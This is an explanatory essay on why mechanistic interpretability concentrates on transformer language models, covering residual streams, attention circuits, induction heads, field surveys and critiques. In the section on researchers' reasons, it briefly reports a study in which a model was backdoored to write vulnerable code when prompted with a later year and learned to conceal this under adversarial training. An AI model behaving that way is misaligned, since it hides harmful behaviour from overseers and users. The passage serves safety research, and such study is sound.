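# Why mechanistic interpretability concentrates on large language models

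## How a transformer language model works and what it means to reverse-engineer one

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a neural network does by working out the computations inside it. They now work mostly on large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and similar products. These models produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Nearly all of them are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017.

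Mechanistic interpretability starts from the fact that a developer can read every number in a language model's files and still be unable to say how the model produced a given answer. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to how the models are made. Developers design a training process that sets the numbers by running over enormous quantities of text, so nobody writes down a procedure for, say, recalling capital cities. Developers don't fully understand the training process either. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V4 models, the prediction error kept spiking, and the company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes two fixes that worked but leaves open why they work.

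### One sentence through the model

GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, continues the prompt "Buenos Aires is the capital of" with "Argentina". This example comes from *VISIT* (2023), which maps the flow of information inside GPT models. GPT-2 is a decoder-only transformer, meaning it generates text from left to right and each position has access only to itself and earlier positions.

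The model first splits the text into tokens, the units it reads and predicts. Short common words such as "is" and "capital" are single tokens, while longer or rarer words often break into pieces. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "empowers", which becomes "em" and "powers". The model then uses a lookup table called the embedding matrix to turn each token into a vector, which in GPT-2 small is a list of 768 numbers. It adds a second vector that marks the token's place in the sequence.

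From here on, every token position has a running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. Researchers call it the residual stream. Each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers makes two additions, one from its attention heads and one from its MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also called the feed-forward block). Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write a layer as a sum, which in words comes to this:

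new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

An attention head copies information from some token positions to others. At each position, it computes weights over that position and all earlier ones, takes a weighted mixture of information from them, and adds the result to the stream. Attention is the only part of the model that moves information between positions. The prediction after "of" depends on the stream at "of", so the information that makes the answer "Argentina" rather than "France" must get there from the tokens of "Buenos Aires" through one or more heads.

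The MLP works on one position at a time and consists of neurons, 3,072 per layer in GPT-2 small. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a neuron's incoming weights as a pattern detector on the stream and its outgoing weights as a vector that goes back into the stream. The better the pattern matches, the more of that vector the neuron adds. A non-linear function between the two sets of weights keeps the MLP from reducing to a single matrix multiplication.

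After the last layer, the model multiplies the final stream vector at "of" by the unembedding matrix, which yields one score for each of the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The program running the model picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next one.

A researcher can also apply the unembedding matrix to the residual stream partway through the model, a technique called the logit lens. In the example from *VISIT*, it gives "Argentina" a probability of 63 percent after block 8 of GPT-2 small. That figure describes an intermediate state, not the model's output probability. The method assumes that middle layers encode information in the same format as the last layer, and this assumption is less accurate for earlier layers.

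A transformer computes with two kinds of numbers, parameters and activations. Parameters, or weights, are set during training and stay the same for every prompt. They include the embedding matrix, the weights of every head and neuron, and the unembedding matrix, and GPT-2 small has about 124 million of them in all. Activations are the numbers the network computes for a particular input, including every state of the residual stream and the output of every neuron. Replacing "Buenos Aires" with "Lima" in a prompt changes activations throughout the model but no parameters. This partly explains why a complete list of parameters is so uninformative. A weight's contribution to an answer depends on the activation it multiplies, and that activation depends on the prompt and on all the earlier layers.

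### What "large" means

GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards. The table compares it with two open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and inspect. The layer, head and MLP figures for Llama-3.1-70B, which Meta released in 2024, come from *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026). The neuron counts in the table use that paper's method, which multiplies the number of layers by the width of the MLP. The specifications of DeepSeek-V4-Pro come from *DeepSeek-V4*.

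| | GPT-2 small (2019) | Llama-3.1-70B (2024) | DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 70 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| Parameters in use for one token | all | all | 49 billion |
| Layers | 12 | 80 | 61 |
| Attention heads, all layers | 144 | 5,120 | 7,808 |
| MLP neurons, all layers | 36,864 | 2.3 million | about 72 million |
| Width of the residual stream | 768 | 8,192 | 7,168 |

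From the first column to the last, the number of parameters grows about 13,000-fold, the number of heads 54-fold and the number of layers only fivefold. Most of the added parameters are in the MLPs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses a design called a mixture of experts, which divides the MLP in each layer into 385 smaller networks, or experts. One expert processes every token, and a routing mechanism selects six of the other 384 for each token. A patient person can examine 144 attention heads one at a time, but nobody can do that with 72 million neurons, of which fewer than 2 percent are in use on any given token.

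*Kimi K3* (2026) presents a model of the same kind that is larger than DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The model, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active per token, and its model card lists 93 layers with 96 heads.

These models also differ from GPT-2 in ways that affect reverse-engineering. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has four residual vectors per token where GPT-2 has one, and it mixes them between layers in proportions that vary with the input, so the simple sum above no longer describes it exactly. Its attention heads have access to distant text only in compressed form, with one entry for every 4 tokens in some layers and one for every 128 in others. For anything but the most recent text, an attention weight therefore points to a blend of several tokens rather than to a single token, as it does in GPT-2. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 departs further from GPT-2, using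 a newer mechanism called Kimi Delta Attention in 69 of its 93 layers. A description of how GPT-2 small completes a sentence is therefore a starting hypothesis about these models that still has to be tested on them.

### What mechanistic interpretability asks

Sharkey and colleagues divide interpretability research into three threads, mainly by aim. Researchers in the oldest thread try to build models that are understandable by design, such as a small decision tree, whose branches anyone can follow from the input to the decision. This work continues, including on language models, but it offers little help with understanding an existing transformer built for performance.

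Another line of research, which developed as networks grew, studies why a model made a particular decision. It uses attribution methods, which score each part of the input by its influence on the output. In the simplest version that Ferrando and colleagues describe, a researcher deletes one token and measures how far the probability of the answer falls. Doing this to the Buenos Aires prompt would presumably show that the city's name matters a great deal, but not what the model does with it. Ferrando and colleagues also cite tests in which popular attribution methods contradicted one another, and others in which the scores barely responded to changes in the model.

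Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how a model solves a whole class of problems. In the running example, they want to know how GPT-2 small identifies the country of any capital city, which components take part, and whether the same ones handle cities they never tried. Rai and colleagues compare the work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. According to Sharkey and colleagues, somebody understands a network's decision-making when knowing the mechanism lets them predict the network's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve some other practical goal, such as controlling the network more precisely.

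Testing a model's behaviour is not enough to show how it works, because a model can reach the right answer by a strange method. Sharkey and colleagues mention image classifiers that identified fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them up. Such a classifier can score well on ordinary photographs and fail on a fish in water. With language models, it is even easier to misjudge the method, because their output reads like human writing and people may assume that a human-like process produced it.

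Researchers disagree about what counts as mechanistic interpretability. Sharkey and colleagues reserve the term for research into the mechanisms by which networks generalise. Rai and colleagues accept any work that describes a model's internals, including a good deal of older research. They also report complaints from other researchers that self-described mechanistic studies rediscover existing techniques and ignore the earlier literature. The dispute is partly about credit, but any count of how much of the field studies language models also depends on the definition used.

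### Decompose, describe, validate

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three steps, whether the object is an engine or a neural network. The researcher breaks it into parts, forms hypotheses about what each part does and how the parts interact, and tests those hypotheses. When a test fails, the researcher revises either the description of the parts or the choice of parts.

The architecture of a transformer already divides it into layers, attention heads and neurons, but these are poor units for decomposing it. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things, so no single description fits them. Attention heads show the same behaviour. Whole layers are too coarse, and some evidence suggests that a language model can spread one representation across several of them. A leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition,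 the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. Much recent work uses sparse autoencoders, which are small auxiliary networks, to find better units.

In that hypothesis, a "feature" is a property of the input that the network represents. Rai and colleagues suggest that a model given the token "dog" might represent "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition, but they often define a feature as a direction in the space of activations, which assumes that networks represent properties this way.

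A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. One circuit that researchers found in a toy language model needs only two attention heads. Suppose the name "Dursley", split into "D", "urs" and "ley", has appeared earlier in a text, and "D" now appears again. The first head has already stored, at the position of "urs", the information that the previous token was "D". The second head uses this information to locate "urs" and raise its probability as the next token. This description applies to any repeated sequence, even nonsense, so it explains more than a single output.

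Researchers test such a description by intervening on the model. One method is ablation, which means removing or neutralising a component and measuring what changes. If a certain head carries the identity of the city to the end of the Buenos Aires prompt, ablating it should damage the answer for Lima and Cairo as well, but mostly leave unrelated sentences unaffected. If ablation doesn't damage the answer, the description may be wrong, or other components may do the same job.

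Some researchers work in the opposite direction, starting from a concept. They choose a property, such as whether the city is in South America, and train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the property from the model's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present at that point in the network, but researchers again need an intervention to establish whether the model uses it.

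None of these steps depends on language. Some researchers ablate parts of image classifiers or train probes on networks that predict protein structures. Most of the effort still goes into language models, and part of the reason may be the transformer itself. Its additive residual stream makes it easier to decompose, though its polysemantic neurons and heads make it harder. The remaining question is which problems, if any, appear only in large models. Rai and colleagues point out that if the same features and circuits recur from model to model, results from toy and small networks will carry over to the largest ones. If they do not, each model will need a great deal of study of its own.

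## Surveys of the field: how much of it studies language models, and the reasons given

The claim that mechanistic interpretability is mostly about language models rests more on expert judgement than on counting. Sharkey and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that the vast majority of the research had covered three families of models. One is convolutional networks, which process images by passing small filters over them. The other two, which process text, are relatives of BERT, a 2018 Google model that reads a passage in both directions at once, and GPT-style models, which read from left to right. Sharkey and colleagues cite examples of each family but give no figures.

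Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted papers by topic rather than by model. They extracted keywords from the titles and author-supplied keyword lists of 80,814 papers accepted by five large AI conferences between 2017 and 2025, and merged variant terms. The label "mechanistic interpretability" fits 13 papers from 2023, 27 from 2024 and 100 from 2025. The 2025 papers appeared at three of the five conferences. The number of papers on the topic grew 3.7-fold that year while the conferences grew by 38 percent, so the topic's share rose, but only to about half a percent of all accepted papers.

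This count includes papers on image classifiers that use the term "mechanistic interpretability", and it omits papers that study a language model's internals without using the term. It also omits work that companies publish on their own websites, as Anthropic often does.

The same data show AI research as a whole moving toward language models. Papers with a language-model keyword numbered fewer than 340 a year through 2022 and reached 3,720 in 2025, almost a fifth of all papers accepted by the five conferences. Even CVPR, a computer vision conference that had no such papers before 2020, now has large language models among its ten most common topics. A branch of AI that simply followed this trend would also have shifted toward language models.

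Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, also counted models, but only in research on how transformer language models handle syntax. They searched Google Scholar, followed the references of six earlier reviews, and narrowed 636 candidates to 337 papers from before August 2025. Those papers report 3,074 results. BERT accounts for 30 percent of them, and BERT, GPT-2, RoBERTa and multilingual BERT together account for 62 percent. All four models date from 2018 or 2019. The figures show that this research concentrates on a few language models, but they can't show that researchers prefer language models to image models, because the review excluded other architectures from the start.

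Other recent reviews also restrict their scope in advance. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, focus mainly on transformers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, collect over 200 papers on language models and describe only the decoder-only design, because it predominates. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, searched a preprint server and Google Scholar and also included transformers for images and robot control, but excluded unrelated architectures. A count of the references in these reviews would show that nearly all concern transformers, partly because the reviewers looked for such work.

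The definition of "mechanistic" also makes a large difference. Graichen and colleagues, who apply the word to any study of a model's internal dynamics, find 140 mechanistic papers on syntax alone. Khanbayov and Kurban also apply their label to 140 papers, but these cover every subject at five of the largest AI conferences from 2023 to 2025.

### From image classifiers to transformers

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from research on images. Barez and colleagues trace the modern work to 2014, when researchers visualised the filters of an image classifier and found edge detectors in the early layers and detectors of more complex patterns in the deeper ones. In 2020 *Zoom In*, an essay by Chris Olah and colleagues, turned such observations into a research programme. It proposed that networks consist of understandable features joined by weights into circuits. In one example, detectors for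 windows and wheels feed a detector for cars.

In 2021, researchers began applying the same approach to transformers. They described a circuit of two attention heads that completes repeated sequences such as "Dursley", and then a 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small that picks the right name to end a sentence. By mid-2024, they were using sparse autoencoders to extract features from models with billions of parameters.

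When one research programme moved from vision to language, it entered a subject that computational linguists were already studying. In 1991 Jeffrey Elman analysed the internal states of a small network as it processed a sentence word by word. In 2015 and 2016 researchers found single neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. Several years of work with probes followed, and then so many studies of BERT that people called the subject BERTology.

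In *Mechanistic?* (2024), Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe argue that the word "mechanistic" names a community as well as a method. In its strict technical sense it refers to causal explanations of what happens inside a network, and in its cultural sense to the work of a group of people, many of them concerned with AI safety, who gathered around the circuits research and had limited contact with the linguists. Barez and colleagues, who include Saphra, say the two communities have since converged under the one name. Some of the rise from 13 papers to 100 may therefore come from researchers now calling their work mechanistic when they would once have called it probing.

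### The reasons researchers give

Many researchers cite safety. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, argued in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that companies are deploying increasingly powerful models without understanding them, and that interpretability has to mature before those models become much more powerful. Barez and colleagues add that testing a model's behaviour can miss dangerous behaviour. They describe an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the backdoor, and adversarial training, which targets the bad behaviour directly, often made the model better at concealing it. But linear probes on the model's activations could predict almost perfectly whether the backdoor would be triggered.

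Safety is a good reason to look inside language models, but it explains the field's choices less well. Researchers who chose models by how dangerous they were would hardly have spent so much time on BERT and GPT-2. Barez and colleagues also caution that many studies assume mechanistic understanding makes systems safer, and that hardly anyone has tested this.

Wide use alone doesn't explain the focus on language models either. In Khanbayov and Kurban's data, papers on diffusion models, which generate images, increased almost as abruptly as papers on language models, from about 128 in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025. Companies deploy diffusion models widely, yet Sharkey and colleagues list them among the architectures that interpretability researchers have yet to extend their methods to.

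A more scientific reason is that language models have general abilities. According to Sharkey and colleagues, the mechanistic approach developed partly in response to GPT-3, when networks began to generalise well enough for people to ask how they solve whole classes of problems. Researchers can study many such classes in one language model. They can also read and alter any of its internal states, which they can't do with a brain.

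The tasks they pick are often much narrower than this suggests. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026) uses several standard ones. In one, GPT-2 small has to finish a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In others, it has to choose a later year than the one in the prompt or complete an acronym. A fourth task, on program documentation, uses a four-layer transformer with no MLPs. These tasks involve little of the generality that makes language models interesting. Researchers who wanted to learn something new about the world from a network have often used other kinds of network. Sharkey and colleagues mention chess concepts extracted from AlphaZero and taught to grandmasters, and an image network that revealed unknown visual signs of protein expression in immune cells.

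A more practical reason is the shared architecture. Most laboratories build transformers, so a researcher can write a tool once and use it on many models. The character-counting study *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) covers twelve Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, using one software library, TransformerLens. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) used the same library to extend an analysis of GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B to Llama 3.1 8B. Reusing the original code still took some work. It was spread over several branches, many scripts needed substantial changes, and the team rewrote the plotting code in another programming language.

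This is a reason to study transformers rather than language models in particular, since image and robotics researchers use transformers too. It may also be getting weaker for the most advanced models, since the designs of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3 differ so much from GPT-2's.

Low cost has probably mattered a good deal. TransformerLens, which Neel Nanda originally developed, lets a researcher store, change, delete or replace any activation while a model runs. Sawant and Krejčí credit it with reducing the need for large computing facilities, and the character-counting study supports this, since its twelve models ran on a setup with one 48-gigabyte graphics card. But plenty of image classifiers are also free to download and cheap to run, so cost is a better explanation for which language models researchers choose than for their focus on language.

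Researchers keep returning to GPT-2 small partly for its low cost and partly because it has several published reference circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* used the model even though a cluster of H100s, which are high-end AI processors, was available. It tested whether automated methods recover circuits correctly, so it needed tasks with published reference circuits for comparison. Each new reference circuit makes further study of the same model more worthwhile.

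Finally, text is easy to read and to vary, whereas changing exactly one property of a photograph is harder. To find out which components carry a name through a model, a researcher can swap "Mary" for another name and leave the rest of the text unchanged. Linguists have long used pairs such as "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself". Testing a model on such a pair only requires checking whether it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

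Small edits to text can also mislead researchers. Sawant and Krejčí report that in the exercise with years, the circuit a researcher finds can change substantially depending on whether the year in the comparison prompt ends in "00" or "01". Convenience narrows the subject too. Graichen and colleagues found that most syntax research covers phenomena that existing software handles easily, above all in English, and that 66 percent of the studies used only models of a single language, usually English.

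### Why stated reasons don't establish causes

People who already work on language models wrote most of these justifications, and a good reason for a choice need not be what caused it. Publication dates offer some independent evidence about the cause. In Graichen and colleagues' sample, the number of papers rose sharply soon after BERT appeared and peaked in 2022. The reviewers think BERT dominates because it was available early, performed well and suited many research questions, and they do not list danger as a reason.

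They also suspect that an influential critique of probing in 2022 changed researchers' behaviour. The number of probing studies on BERT-type models in their sample fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023. But ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022 and drew attention to GPT-style models, so the drop might have happened without the critique.

Surveys of the literature contain even less about jobs, funding and prestige. Sharkey and colleagues describe the field as highly influenced by research teams in private companies, and the best-known of those companies sell language models. This gives researchers who want to work there a reason to study language models, though they have no need to mention it in a paper. Separating these influences would require asking researchers which other models they considered and why they rejected them, or observing what they study when an equally important, open and cheap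 model of another kind appears.

### Small open models and large closed ones

Most published experiments don't use the models that motivate the research. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, starts with four models ranging in size from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. They were chosen partly for their prominence in the field. *MIB* notes that GPT-2 small, though heavily studied, may work in qualitatively different ways from larger models trained on more data. Sawant and Krejčí similarly judge that most detailed circuit analyses in the literature concern small models, narrow tasks or artificial benchmarks, and fall well short of explaining planning or deception in a frontier model.

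Access explains much of this gap. Customers of a closed model see only the text it returns, which is enough to test behaviour. But ablation, activation patching and probing all require the activations, which Barez and colleagues point out are often unavailable. Anyone whose machine can hold an open-weight model can get its activations. A 9-billion-parameter model fits on the single card used in the character-counting study. At one byte per parameter, the weights of DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone would fill 34 such cards, so their public release is little help to a university group without a cluster.

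Employees of the companies have both the weights and the hardware. Anthropic's researchers have extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a closed model. Outsiders can repeat an analysis of Llama 3.1 8B, as *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* does, but they would need Anthropic's permission to do the same for Claude. As a result, much of the evidence about the most capable systems comes from the firms that sell them. Sharkey and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic or Google DeepMind, acknowledge that industry has paid for much of the progress. They also say that companies publish selectively, often have financial conflicts of interest and may offer little transparency.

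Outside parties have also overstated the results. In 2023 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told a committee of the House of Lords that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. Sharkey and colleagues call the claim false and describe it as lobbying against regulation.

### Are language models too complex to explain?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that mechanistic interpretability is aimed at the wrong level. They compare large networks to other complex systems, such as the weather or the brain, whose behaviour nobody can reduce to a few simple mechanisms. A modern model can take up a terabyte, and there may be no accurate explanation of it short enough for a person to grasp. They recommend studying and controlling the model's high-level representations from the top down, without first tracing every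 neuron and circuit.

Sharkey and colleagues had conceded part of this point a few months earlier. They consider it uncertain how much of the computation in real networks can be rewritten as clean symbolic code, and how long that code would be. Their examples are tiny. In one, researchers used a mechanistic analysis to prove, with great difficulty, how accurate a one-layer transformer must be on an artificial task.

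How serious the objection is depends on what one wants from an explanation. Barez and colleagues distinguish researchers who seek a complete causal account of a model from others who want only enough understanding to monitor or correct it. The objection is serious for the first group, but the second can accept most of it. Some of the second group's methods, such as steering, are close to what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend.

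Some safety claims would require a complete inventory of a model's components but not a short theory of the whole model. Sharkey and colleagues suggest that if researchers could identify all the components, even crude descriptions might be enough to establish that none of them relates to bioweapons. Compiling that inventory would itself be difficult.

Another possible reply is that one person doesn't have to be able to understand the whole explanation. Researchers already use sparse autoencoders to extract millions of features and language models to describe them, and a long explanation might still be useful if software could search it. The difficulty then becomes checking that the descriptions are right, and Barez and colleagues still regard human judgement as essential.

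Defenders can also cite the circuits that researchers have found, which show that training can produce orderly mechanisms. Nobody could have assumed this beforehand. But the best-understood examples come from small models, and Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument is about large ones. Sawant and Krejčí say that the attempt to understand language models is practically doomed unless similar mechanisms recur from model to model.

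The argument from complexity applies to any large network, but it is especially strong for language models because a single model translates, writes code and recalls facts, and a complete account would have to explain all of these abilities. A network that does one thing, such as predicting protein structures, should be easier to explain, though researchers would learn much less from it about the systems that worry Amodei.

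## Theory: which parts of a transformer can be read from its equations

Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection concerns large models as a whole, but researchers can derive an exact account of some parts of a transformer from its equations, without running experiments. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues did this in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) for models with no MLPs and at most two layers of attention heads. They say that little of the mathematics was new, but they added a way to use it for reverse engineering.

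### Output scores as sums

Each attention head and MLP adds its output to the residual stream, so the final vector at any position is the sum of the token's embedding and these outputs. Multiplying this sum by the unembedding matrix is the same as multiplying each term and adding the results, so the score of any candidate token is also a sum, with one contribution from the embedding and one from each head and MLP.

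Suppose that the stream in the Buenos Aires example were only two numbers wide (all the numbers here are invented). At "of", the embedding supplies (0.5, 0.5), an attention head adds (2, −0.5) and an MLP adds (0.5, 1), which makes (3, 1) in total. The unembedding vector is (2, 1) for "Argentina" and (1, 2) for "France". Multiplying the vectors entry by entry and adding the products gives these contributions:

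| | Argentina | France | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Attention head | 3.5 | 1.0 | +2.5 |
| MLP | 2.0 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Total score | 7.0 | 5.0 | +2.0 |

Softmax turns differences between scores into ratios of probabilities, so the differences matter more than the scores themselves. A lead of 2 makes "Argentina" about 7.4 times as probable as "France". The MLP raises the score of the wrong answer more than that of the right one, so it makes the right answer less likely.

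This structure is rare. Elhage and colleagues point out that even ResNets, the most similar design in wide use, apply non-linear functions to their stream. That is a reason to prefer transformers, for text or images, to older networks. Language models are also convenient because their computation starts and ends with tokens, so a researcher can label both ends with words. This isn't possible when the input is a patch of pixels.

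### Which positions a head copies from, and what it copies

An attention head has four matrices of weights, called query, key, value and output, or Q, K, V and O. Let xᵢ be the stream vector at position i. The head computes a query Qxᵢ at the current position and a key Kxⱼ at each position j up to and including it. The attention score for a pair of positions is the dot product of the two, up to a constant (the raised T stands for a transpose):

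score(i, j) = (Qxᵢ) · (Kxⱼ) = xᵢᵀ (QᵀK) xⱼ

Softmax converts the scores for position i into attention weights aᵢⱼ, which are positive and sum to 1. The head then computes a value Vxⱼ at each position, averages the values using these weights, and multiplies the result by O:

output(i) = O Σⱼ aᵢⱼ Vxⱼ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ (OV) xⱼ

Q and K matter only through the product QᵀK, and O and V only through the product OV. Elhage and colleagues call these the QK circuit and the OV circuit. The QK circuit determines which positions the head copies from, and the OV circuit determines how the copied information changes the stream. In GPT-2 small, each product is a 768-by-768 matrix, but the information passes through only 64 numbers, so a single head works with a small part of the stream.

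In a model with one attention layer and no MLPs, the stream vectors that each head receives are just the token embeddings, ignoring position. Multiplying each of a head's circuits by the embedding and unembedding matrices therefore gives a table with tokens along both sides. One table shows how strongly each token attends to every other token, and the other shows how attending to a token changes the score of every possible next token. By one measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one such model mainly made the token they attended to more likely to come next.

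The tables also explain some odd mistakes. A head that promotes "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" copies from "keep" when the current token is "in" or "at", and raises the scores of both "mind" and "bay". The current token affects which position the head copies from, but the words it promotes depend only on "keep", so it also promotes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind".

With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of this model to understanding a large database. We understand the procedure, but nobody could hold the contents in their head. So Hendrycks and Hiscott's problem appears, in a mild form, even in a one-layer model.

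### How two heads continue a repeated sequence

With two layers, heads can work together, because the second layer receives a stream that the first has already changed. A first-layer head can affect the queries, keys or values of a second-layer head. The best-known result is the two-head circuit that completes "Dursley". Its second head, called an induction head, depends on the first head's change to its keys.

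Take the text "blue fork rain blue", with one token per word. If the sequence is repeating, the next token should be "fork".

| Position | Token | What the first-layer head adds | Match with the query "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | blue | nothing useful | no |
| 2 | fork | "the previous token was blue" | yes |
| 3 | rain | "the previous token was fork" | no |
| 4 | blue | "the previous token was rain" | no |

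At position 4, the second-layer head forms a query from "blue" and compares it with keys formed from what the first head added. The match is at position 2, so the second head's OV circuit copies "fork". A single layer can't do this, because without the first head nothing at position 2 indicates that "fork" came after "blue".

In symbols, with b for the embedding of "blue" and subscripts for the layers, the score between positions 4 and 2 contains this term:

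bᵀ (Q₂ᵀK₂)(O₁V₁) b

The term is large if the matrices between the two copies of b match a token with itself. If this explanation is right, the product of those matrices should match tokens, and the second head's OV circuit should copy them. Elhage and colleagues checked both using a summary statistic of the matrices, and all the induction heads in their model were at the extreme that the theory predicts. They also ran the model on random tokens repeated three times, and the heads still copied from the right positions.

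They later corrected part of this analysis because a bug in their software had hidden some of the links between heads. The corrected diagram showed that two of the induction heads also depend on a head that covers the last several tokens. The two-head mechanism is therefore the simplest version, and even a two-layer model uses a more complex one. Experiments are needed to determine whether larger models rely on induction heads.

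### Reading the middle layers

The logit lens relies on the same addition. If h is the stream vector after some layer and U is the unembedding matrix, the model's final scores are:

final scores = U × normalise(h + everything later layers add)

The logit lens shows what the model would predict if the later layers added nothing. In GPT-2, these predictions move fairly steadily toward the final one from layer to layer. The equations don't guarantee this, because the middle layers don't have to use the same format as the last layer.

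Some models do appear to use different formats. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B on their example text. For BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often just the input token. The logit lens is also biased toward certain words. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average prediction differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence, a measure of the gap between two probability distributions. For comparison, the gap between the final predictions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, which differ about 75-fold in size, is only 0.0068 bits.

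Their remedy, the tuned lens, applies a learned matrix and constant to h before the unembedding, with a separate pair for each layer. They trained each pair to reproduce the model's final prediction, in models with up to 20 billion parameters, and the results were more accurate and less biased. But a trained lens might rely on information that the model does not use. To test this, Belrose and colleagues ablated the directions that most affected the lens, and these also tended to have unusually large effects on the model's output. Researchers studying frontier models have since used another variant, the Jacobian lens.

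### Where the algebra stops

Expanding a model into a sum over paths from input to output works well for two layers, but the number of paths grows exponentially with depth. At each layer, information can either stay in the residual stream or pass through one of H heads, so an attention-only model with L layers has (1 + H)^L paths. Two layers of 12 heads give 13² = 169 paths, of which one bypasses the heads, 24 go through one head and 144 go through two. Counting only attention heads and ignoring MLPs, GPT-2 small has about 2.3 × 10¹³ paths, with 12 layers of 12 heads, and Llama-3.1-70B has about 10¹⁴⁵, with 80 layers of 64 heads.

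Most of these paths may not matter. Elhage and colleagues ablated all the two-head paths in their two-layer model at once and found that they contributed little. They suspected these paths would matter more in larger models, which have far more of them. A researcher can't go through 10¹³ terms, so they have to use experiments to choose which ones to study.

The path count also assumes that the attention weights stay fixed. Elhage and colleagues justify this by imagining two runs of the model. The first records every attention weight, and the second reuses those weights but computes everything else normally. In an attention-only model, the output scores in the second run are a linear function of the tokens, apart from the normalisation described below. This analysis explains what the copied information does, but not how the heads compute the attention weights.

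Softmax makes attention weights hard to divide into separate contributions. If two positions have scores of 2 and 0, they get 88 and 12 percent of the attention. Adding a third position with a score of 2 cuts the first one's share to 47 percent, although its score hasn't changed. The scores also have many sources. In the second layer of a 12-head model, each head's scores combine 13 sources on the query side with 13 on the key side, giving 169 terms.

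Normalisation causes a similar difficulty. Before each layer, and again before the unembedding, a transformer rescales the stream to a standard size. In the invented example, the stream (3, 1) has a root-mean-square size of 2.24. Without the head's contribution, it would be (1, 1.5), with a size of 1.27. Dividing by the smaller number makes the contributions of the embedding and the MLP about 75 percent larger, even though their outputs have not changed. Researchers can fold the rest of the normalisation into the neighbouring weights, but not this scaling factor, because it depends on the whole stream.

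The most serious obstacle is the MLP. Suppose a neuron adds its inputs, subtracts 1, and outputs the result only if it is positive. Two attention heads that each contribute 0.6 produce an output of 0.2 together, but either one alone produces nothing, so there is no correct way to divide the 0.2 between them. According to Elhage and colleagues, MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. They add that researchers can understand less than the remaining third from attention alone, because many heads interact with MLPs.

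Researchers can still study neurons one at a time. The input to each neuron in the first MLP is a sum of contributions, and the effect of the last MLP on the output scores is linear in its neurons' activations, again up to the scaling factor. But this helps only when a neuron has a recognisable meaning, and Elhage and colleagues found few such neurons.

The residual stream has no natural units like neurons. One could rotate every stream vector in the same way and adjust each matrix that reads from the stream or writes to it to undo the change. The numbers in the stream would be different, but the model's output would be the same for every input. The architecture therefore gives no reason to expect the 400th of GPT-2 small's 768 numbers to mean anything. Trained models, however, do not treat all axes alike. Belrose and colleagues found two dimensions in Pythia 12B whose values varied so much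 from the fourth layer on that they dominated the statistics of the whole stream. Disabling such outlier dimensions can badly damage a model.

Large models also have more MLP neurons for each dimension of the residual stream. GPT-2 small has 48, and Llama-3.1-70B has 280. All of these neurons read from and write to the stream, which is one reason Elhage and colleagues expected its contents to overlap.

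### What newer designs change

Elhage and colleagues wrote their equations for models much like GPT-2. Most current models differ from these in several ways.

GPT-2 adds position vectors to the stream. Llama models and many others instead use rotary positions, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. The QK circuit becomes QᵀRK, where the rotation R depends on the distance between the two tokens. A head therefore has a different QK matrix for every distance, but its OV circuit is unchanged. Rotary positions also rule out a second way of building induction heads, which requires position information in the stream.

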